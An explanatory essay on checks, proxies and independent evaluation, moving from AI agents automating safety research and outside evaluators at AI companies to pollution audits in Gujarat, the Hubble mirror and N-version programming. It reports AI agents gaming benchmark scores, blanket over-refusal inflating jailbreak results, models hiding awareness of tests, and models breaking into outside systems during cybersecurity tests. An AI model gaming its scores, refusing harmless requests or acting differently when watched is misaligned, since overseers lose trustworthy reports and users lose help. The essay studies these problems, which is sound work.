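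The obvious check is to compare conversations in which the model suspected a test with those in which it did not. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of conversations, 1,000 test conversations would leave only 40 for the second group. If the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of unsuspecting conversations, there would be a 67 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour among the 40. Some of the 40 may also belong in the first group, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In AISI's study of cheating, models often left no written reasoning about the cheating. Training a model to stop mentioning its suspicions might therefore remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

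### Safety research with a score attached

AI companies also want AI to do some AI safety research, which means that safety work would also aim at a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a test of this at Anthropic in August 2026. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as lying under pressure, flattering the user and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

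Their scoring system guards against several of the faults described above. For each benchmark they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers then combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies k shares together and takes the kth root. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. Agents could not see the test questions. The researchers excluded methods that clearly damaged general ability and kept one further benchmark secret for each failure.

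The leading method also improved on the original model in the secret benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly carried over to open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a result.

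Chen and colleagues also repeated the work with fewer safeguards. They scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, and the team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. On a second prompt injection benchmark the same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap, and on a third it made the model worse than the original, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent.

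They then did the same with jailbreaks, which are disguised requests for harmful help. Three teams each worked on one benchmark, and on average their winning methods made almost no difference to results on the tests they had not been scored on. The easiest way to score well was to refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 95 per cent of the gap, compared with 43 per cent for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the trained model had an excellent jailbreak score but answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

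Even with the full set of safeguards in place, the winning methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability missed these losses because it used too few questions to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. The last gains on the leaderboard may also have brought little real improvement. In the conversation tests for deception, where a lower score is safer, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. This pattern resembles the over-optimisation curves for reward models, although Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures and regard the question as open.

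They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The identical copies on Chatbot Arena would have gained their 17 points in the same way. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Somebody still had to decide that these ten failures were worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make such decisions. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again. The judgments they were confident about yielded 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. Other researchers would pick the same favourite an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's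 GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even the 60 per cent is only marginally better than guessing. The reference answers are also opinions, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had too little time and no web search.

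Models do much better when someone gives them both the problem and the score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate program ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. The study also shows how much depends on the choice of measure. The leading models' performance has doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, but every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, when measured by final score on the same problems.

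These experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show that choosing a problem is harder for AI than solving one. They do suggest how a measure could replace its purpose in safety research. If agents make it easy to reduce any failure that has a benchmark, a company will probably do more of that work and may start counting it as progress on safety in general. I've seen no evidence that any company has started counting it this way.

 

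In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) takes the more hopeful view that handing such tasks to AI would free people to decide which measures are worth improving and to work on dangers that have no measure yet. That depends on people being able to understand what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code and dense technical notes. Researchers who read the records often came away with a wrong impression. The scores often didn't reflect the purpose of the task, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to raise them.

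*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research of this kind could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The risk is lower for the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, because anyone can rerun the benchmarks. It is higher for new or very rare failures, which have no benchmark. Agents then have no score to improve, and a report that lists only benchmark scores will omit these failures.

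## Appointing an independent checker

A company that reports on its own safety decides which failures the report covers. An outsider may notice what the company leaves out, but a measurement or review is independent only if the person doing it gains nothing from a particular result. Whether a hired outsider meets that condition depends largely on the terms of the job.

Suppose the landlord in the heating example wants someone to measure the air temperature at the desks. If the engineers choose the inspector, they can pick one known for generous readings. If they also pay, the inspector will want to please them in order to be hired again. They may unlock only the warm rooms, or ask to see the report first and then withhold it. If nobody repeats any of the measurements, the inspector can write down 20 degrees for every desk without visiting the building. So the landlord has to settle who chooses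 the inspector, who pays, what the inspector may see, who may publish the findings, and who checks the inspector's work. Paying the inspector a bonus for every cold desk wouldn't help, because it would be a reason to report desks as cold even when they aren't.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Auditors who skipped their factory visits seem to have been fairly common in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state's High Court required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and made them liable to lose certification for a false report.

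*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements without warning, to find out what the plants were emitting. The limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the college engineers found 59 per cent over it. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading attracts little attention, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range.

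Auditors visited by appointment, so a plant could have run its filters harder on the day of the visit. That may explain part of the gap, but emissions vary too much for most plants to have controlled them to just under the limit. The 59 per cent is also not an estimate for the whole state, because the researchers chose these plants partly based on who audited them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

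1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. College engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

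Even if each plant has only a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invents the readings for ten plants has an 89 per cent chance that the engineers will visit at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

To score auditors for the bonus, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading from each auditor's reading, divided the difference by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, and averaged the results over the pollutants. This score estimates the discrepancy, M − G, using the engineers' reading as a stand-in for G. The score is also a proxy. Because it averages positive and negative differences, an auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could look accurate.

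### What the reform changed

Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56 per cent of readings at ordinary plants within the limits, while the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

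Among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed terms. This rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. It is probably the most useful result for anyone who has to appoint a checker.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator rarely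 imposed serious penalties for small breaches. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70 per cent of the time, but it did so less than 10 per cent of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

The average reduction is less secure than the change in reporting because it depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had bad records and other samples from them were also far above average.

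The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. A sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately and get meaningful estimates. Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that the bonus and the repeat visits had effects of their own, though neither comes from a random comparison. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been drifting down, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors at ordinary plants also reported more accurately after the engineers had recently visited one of their clients.

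Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if there were repeat visits but no random assignment. Someone who copies only the cheapest part of the reform therefore shouldn't expect the same result.

In 2015 the regulator changed the audit rules statewide and made random assignment of auditors standard. The experiment is good evidence for that change, but it lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period, the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

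### Independence inside one organisation: NASA

An engineering organisation that can't bring in outsiders to check its work can still separate the checkers from the people they check. NASA, the American space agency, does this for its most critical software through a programme called independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does what the mission needs. Validation guards against target substitution, since a program can meet every requirement and still be wrong for the job.

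NASA set up the programme in 1993, after recommendations from the National Research Council and from the commission that investigated how a leaking booster rocket seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The analysts work mainly in Fairmont, West Virginia, away from the centres that build most of the spacecraft.

The engineering standard for this kind of work calls for technical, managerial and financial independence. The analysts must not have helped write the software, and they form their own understanding of the problem rather than relying on the developers'. They decide which parts to examine and how, and they report to NASA's safety office. Their core budget comes from the agency, so a project manager can't save money by cancelling the check. Projects must respond to the problems the analysts raise.

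This arrangement does well on the heating example's criteria of choice, pay and access, but the analysts and developers share an employer that wants the mission to fly.

There is less evidence on what such checks achieve than there is from Gujarat. In the early 1980s, before the programme existed, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried the method on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar earlier ones. It concluded that the checks had neither helped the process nor improved the product, but four projects are too few to be conclusive. Later studies estimated that the programme saves money, because faults cost less to fix when found early. However, the programme funded those studies of its own value, much as the Gujarat factories paid their own auditors. Counting the faults that analysts find doesn't show how much the checks add, since the developers'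 own tests might have caught some of them later. A randomised comparison would give much better evidence, but few managers would leave a spacecraft unchecked for an experiment.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, now had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives their number as six. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

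OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
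| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR took no payment for its first long assessment, but used free computing from Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What may the checker see? | The plant's emissions, by appointment | The same | Internal tools and information, much as employees do | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
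| Who controls the report? | The auditor, who depends on the plant for work | The auditor | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

The two companies offer quite different access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and expects to negotiate broader access in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months, also with limited access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but points out that OpenAI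 has not met Altman's pledge.

These arrangements look best on payment, at least for METR and Transluce. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would resemble Gujarat's central pool, but Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, while both AI companies still decide which evaluators to let in.

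Neither company appears to have arranged a second check like that of the college engineers, who went back to the same chimney and measured again. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least compare them with the public version. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This will show readers some of the limits of the work, but not whether Transluce did it well.

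METR's right to publish has varied between projects. When it tested the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could then edit. For a review in October, Anthropic could veto publication but did not remove anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

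Deeper access can make a check better informed but harder for others to verify. METR could state its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions, which is much better than silence, but readers still have to take its interpretation largely on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations.

### Agreeing with the conclusion, not the argument

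The October review shows why a checker's verdict should have more than one part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which here means AI models acting against their makers' intentions. It concluded that the risk was low and supported this with numbered claims, including that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

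Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

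An inspector who visits the office building in June might likewise agree that the desks are warm, but add that the boiler is broken. If the landlord hears only that the desks are warm, the boiler will still be broken when the building needs heating in November.

The support that METR accepted is also likely to go out of date soonest. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Even at the lower figure, a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities needs checking again fairly soon.

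For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an agreement made before the company announced employee-like access. They described the review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but they couldn't look for evidence it had left out. METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its verdict was also divided, because it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company had set as an early warning.

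Anyone who commissions a check can ask the checker in advance to state whether they accept the conclusion, which supporting claims they accept, and what change would overturn their verdict.

### Knowledge, cost and capture

People who work on a system every day know it better than a visitor does, but how much that matters depends on the measurement. The college engineers in Gujarat only had to sample the same smoke with standard equipment, so they didn't need to understand how the plant was run. They did use the same methods as the auditors, so an error in the method could have affected both (see the next section). Judging whether an AI company's safeguards work takes much more inside knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise while the company is using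 it internally, and can't see the procedures on which safety partly depends. That argument supports giving outsiders more access. It also exposes a weakness in Transluce's terms, since its public report can't include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Outsiders can also find things that insiders have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. The group that exposed Volkswagen only had to measure the exhaust on a road, and did so without knowing how the company's software worked.

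Preparing for a checker can be useful in itself. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while gathering records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

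Independent checks cost more than dependent ones. The reformed audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice what plants had been paying, although the cheaper audits had often reported invented numbers. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and their estimate of clean-up costs is incomplete. METR's long assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, which is very little for a company of that size. Independent checking also adds a less obvious security risk, because a checker who holds a company's secrets becomes another target for thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either.

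Capture, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of the organisation it is checking, is harder to rule out. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can end whatever authority METR has.

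METR's willingness to criticise the risk report counts only slightly against the charge, because nobody can see the criticisms that a captured checker would have left out. The same audit firms in Gujarat reported quite differently when the plants could no longer choose or dismiss them, which suggests that the objection about authority deserves more attention than the one about friendships. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for fees, but it does for access, and an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report is in much the same position as an auditor who expects to lose a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where a checker needs a long time to learn the client's business, an outside body could assign the checker for several years. If the company could not end the appointment early, the checker would have time to learn the system and less reason to fear giving an unwelcome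 report.

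## Checking a result twice by different means

Even an honest checker with full access misses some faults, so programmes often pay for a second check where a failure would be expensive. The second check helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose an inspector misses a cracked pump casing with probability 0.1. If a second inspector is equally good and misses cracks independently of the first, the probability that both miss the crack is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

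Now suppose a fifth of the misses happen because the lamp over the bench is too dim, which affects both inspectors. This is common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at the same time. If p is the chance that one inspector misses a crack and β is the share of misses with a common cause, both miss it with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 ≈ 0.026.

That is more than two and a half times the figure for independent checks, and about three-quarters of it comes from the lamp.

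| Arrangement | Chance that everyone misses the crack |
|---|---|
| One inspector | 0.1 |
| Two inspectors, nothing in common | 0.01 |
| Two inspectors, a fifth of misses in common | 0.026 |
| Three inspectors, a fifth in common | 0.021 |
| Two inspectors, a tenth in common | 0.018 |

A third inspector under the same lamp hardly helps, and even a hundred could not bring the figure below 0.02. A better lamp that halves β does more and probably costs less. Common causes also matter more as the individual checks get better. If each inspector missed only 1 crack in 100, independence would predict that both miss 1 in 10,000, but with β still at a fifth, both would miss about 21 in 10,000. The formula is hard to use because people seldom know β until something has gone wrong.

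### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990, and within two months its managers announced that it would not focus properly. It should have put 70 per cent of a star's light within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of the image (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but it spread that light over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the blur to the main mirror, which was too flat towards the edge, an error ten times the permitted size.

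The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had shaped the mirror by repeatedly reflecting light off its surface and polishing wherever the reflection showed an error. A spherical mirror is easy to test this way, but Hubble's needed a slightly different curve, so the opticians tested it through a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped mirror look like a sphere. A null corrector acts as a template, so if it is assembled wrongly, the opticians will polish the mirror very accurately into the wrong shape.

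Perkin-Elmer designed a new kind of null corrector for Hubble, a reflective one with two small mirrors and a lens. NASA accepted the company's plan to measure the corrector's parts very carefully and then rely on it alone, both to guide the polishing and to verify the result.

The spacing between the parts had to be right to within 10 micrometres. Staff positioned the lens by reflecting a beam of light off the polished end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole in it kept the beam centred. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away beside the hole, and the beam apparently bounced off the cap instead of the rod. This put the lens 1.3 millimetres out of place, or 130 times the tolerance. The adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough to reach the position indicated by the faulty measurement, so the staff added spacers. Most of the records were missing,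 so the investigators reconstructed these events by re-enacting them in a laboratory. They could measure the misplaced lens directly because the device was still at the top of the test tower.

Two other instruments had shown the error during manufacture. One was an inverse null corrector, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. Staff put it under the reflective null corrector to align the equipment each time they tested the mirror. They should have seen straight light and dark lines, but they saw a distortion that no adjustment would remove, and they blamed the inverse corrector. The other was a refractive null corrector, an older type made only of lenses. They used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. It showed the same kind of distortion, but they dismissed it as the less precise device.

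Perkin-Elmer wanted a test accurate to 0.01 wavelengths of the test light. The investigators found that the refractive corrector was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse corrector to 0.14, so both were precise enough to detect the mirror's error of about 0.4. Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the reflective device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", although nobody had defined those words and the investigators could find no record of any certification. The engineers had come to define a correct mirror as one that agreed with the reflective device. By that standard the mirror was excellent, because it matched its template more closely than the contract required.

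The conflicting results deeply worried some people in the division that made the mirror, but their concerns went no further than the division's manager. Quality inspectors were shut out of the room where the reflective corrector was assembled, and in any case they reported to the project manager. Most test procedures did not state the expected results, so inexperienced staff could not recognise a bad one. NASA had paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak tested with null correctors of a completely different design. The investigators had every reason to believe the spare had the right shape, but nobody had used Kodak's mirror or instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's.

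A full test of the assembled Hubble telescope would have cost about as much as its optics, because it required two more mirrors at least as big as Hubble's. People at the time thought a less accurate test was not worth doing, but a much cruder one would have caught an error this large. An advisory group recommended some cruder tests when costs had risen several-fold and the programme was close to cancellation.

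The pump arithmetic assumes that one alarm is enough to stop a bad pump, and that assumption fails in this case. When a casing is cracked, exactly one of two independent inspectors will raise the alarm 18 per cent of the time. If the manager dismisses half of those lone alarms, the share of cracks that get through rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the same as with one inspector.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

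Hubble's makers had different instruments and ignored two of them. Software engineers have tried using every result instead, in a method called N-version programming. Separate people write programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the answer that most of them give. A spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a design fault, because the copy has the same fault. The method's advocates expected separately written programs to have unrelated faults.

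Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that expectation. They asked 27 students at universities in Virginia and California to each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

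The 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, they failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one written in California failed on every one of them too. If those two programs had failed independently, they would have been expected to fail together less than once.

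About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

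Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers in the original experiment had worked too casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

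Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that counting identical faults is the wrong test. A vote goes wrong when most programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. The Los Angeles group had not published the data needed to check for such failures. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA group then ran a similar test on 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its programmers followed a method close to the one the critics preferred, and one of the critics took part. This group also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. That seems to settle the question for small programs like these, but not for the much larger ones that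 control real equipment.

Voting among three programs still helped. It cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 700 to about 40 in the 1986 experiment, and from about 6,000 to 200 in NASA's. But given the individual failure rates in the 1986 experiment, voting would have cut failures to about 1 per million if the programs had failed independently. A buyer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 40.

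The error matters most in systems that must be extremely reliable. American aviation rules allow critical systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can demonstrate independence at that level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

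The old objection to the method was the cost of writing each program several times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again because AI writes programs cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, the same misconceptions probably affect each of them. Different models may have less in common, but they were trained on much of the same text, so somebody would need to repeat the million-input test before trusting the vote.

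### When a second check makes things worse

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued that redundancy can increase risk. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he examined proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Each added guard increases the chance of employing someone who would help to steal nuclear material. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a site with 100 guards has a 9.5 per cent chance of employing at least one.

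An extra safeguard can also cause the accident. In 1966 some of the fuel in the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant. Sagan's other two concerns are that people may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking, and that an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks.

The pump formula can be used to estimate roughly how much less careful two inspectors would have to become to do worse than one careful inspector. If a fifth of their misses are in common, each would have to miss more than 27 per cent of cracks instead of 10. That is a large increase, but it could happen on a dull job where nobody can trace a missed crack to the person who missed it.

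Knowing about a second check can also make people more careful. When pollution auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers might repeat their measurements, they reported more accurately (see the previous section). Each auditor signed a report that somebody later compared with another, whereas two inspectors who approve the same faulty pump can each blame the other. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Sagan's pessimism. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people constantly watch one another's work and accidents are rare. But they had picked organisations with good records, so their cases can't show how often the same habits fail elsewhere. Sagan did not want to abolish redundancy, but his argument implies that anyone proposing a second safeguard should list the new failures it makes possible.

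### Two detectors and a loose cable

Particle physicists have been unusually willing to fund checks that use different methods. The Large Hadron Collider, a ring-shaped machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the ring. About 3,000 people work on each. The detectors have different magnets, and ATLAS measures the energy of electrons and photons with liquid argon, while CMS uses crystals. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle with nearly the same mass, about 126 billion electronvolts according to ATLAS and 125 according to CMS. It was the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Because the detectors were separate, a fault in the CMS crystals could not have produced the matching signal in ATLAS.

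The two teams still share the proton beams and much of the theory they use to estimate what ordinary collisions look like. Random fluctuations can also produce similar results in both experiments. In December 2015 each team reported a small excess of photon pairs at around 750 billion electronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The excess had disappeared by the following August, when the teams had more data. Neither team had claimed a discovery, because physicists who search a wide range of masses expect a few excesses by chance.

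Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. In September 2011 physicists on OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The estimated error was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was an unlikely explanation. Some physicists suspected that the timing was wrong because CERN produced the neutrinos in long pulses, which made it hard to tell when any one of them had set out. CERN therefore sent very short pulses, and in November OPERA reported that 20 neutrinos had again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

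That repeat removed one possible error but used the same clock connections. The team later found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A smaller clock fault partly offset this delay. Records of cosmic-ray muons that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector helped to confirm the cable fault. They showed that OPERA's clock had shifted relative to its neighbour's in 2008 and stayed wrong until the team fixed the cable. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, had also timed neutrinos from the short pulses without using the faulty connection, and found that they travelled at the speed of light.

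The November run was a careful and worthwhile test of the explanation it was designed for. It was a poor check on the result as a whole because it shared the earlier measurement's source of error, and recording more neutrinos would have made the wrong answer more precise without correcting it.

### Is the proof valid, and is it a proof of the right thing?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The 17-million-line proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts review. The certificate treats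 the validity of the proof and the wording of the theorem separately, and each needed a different kind of check.

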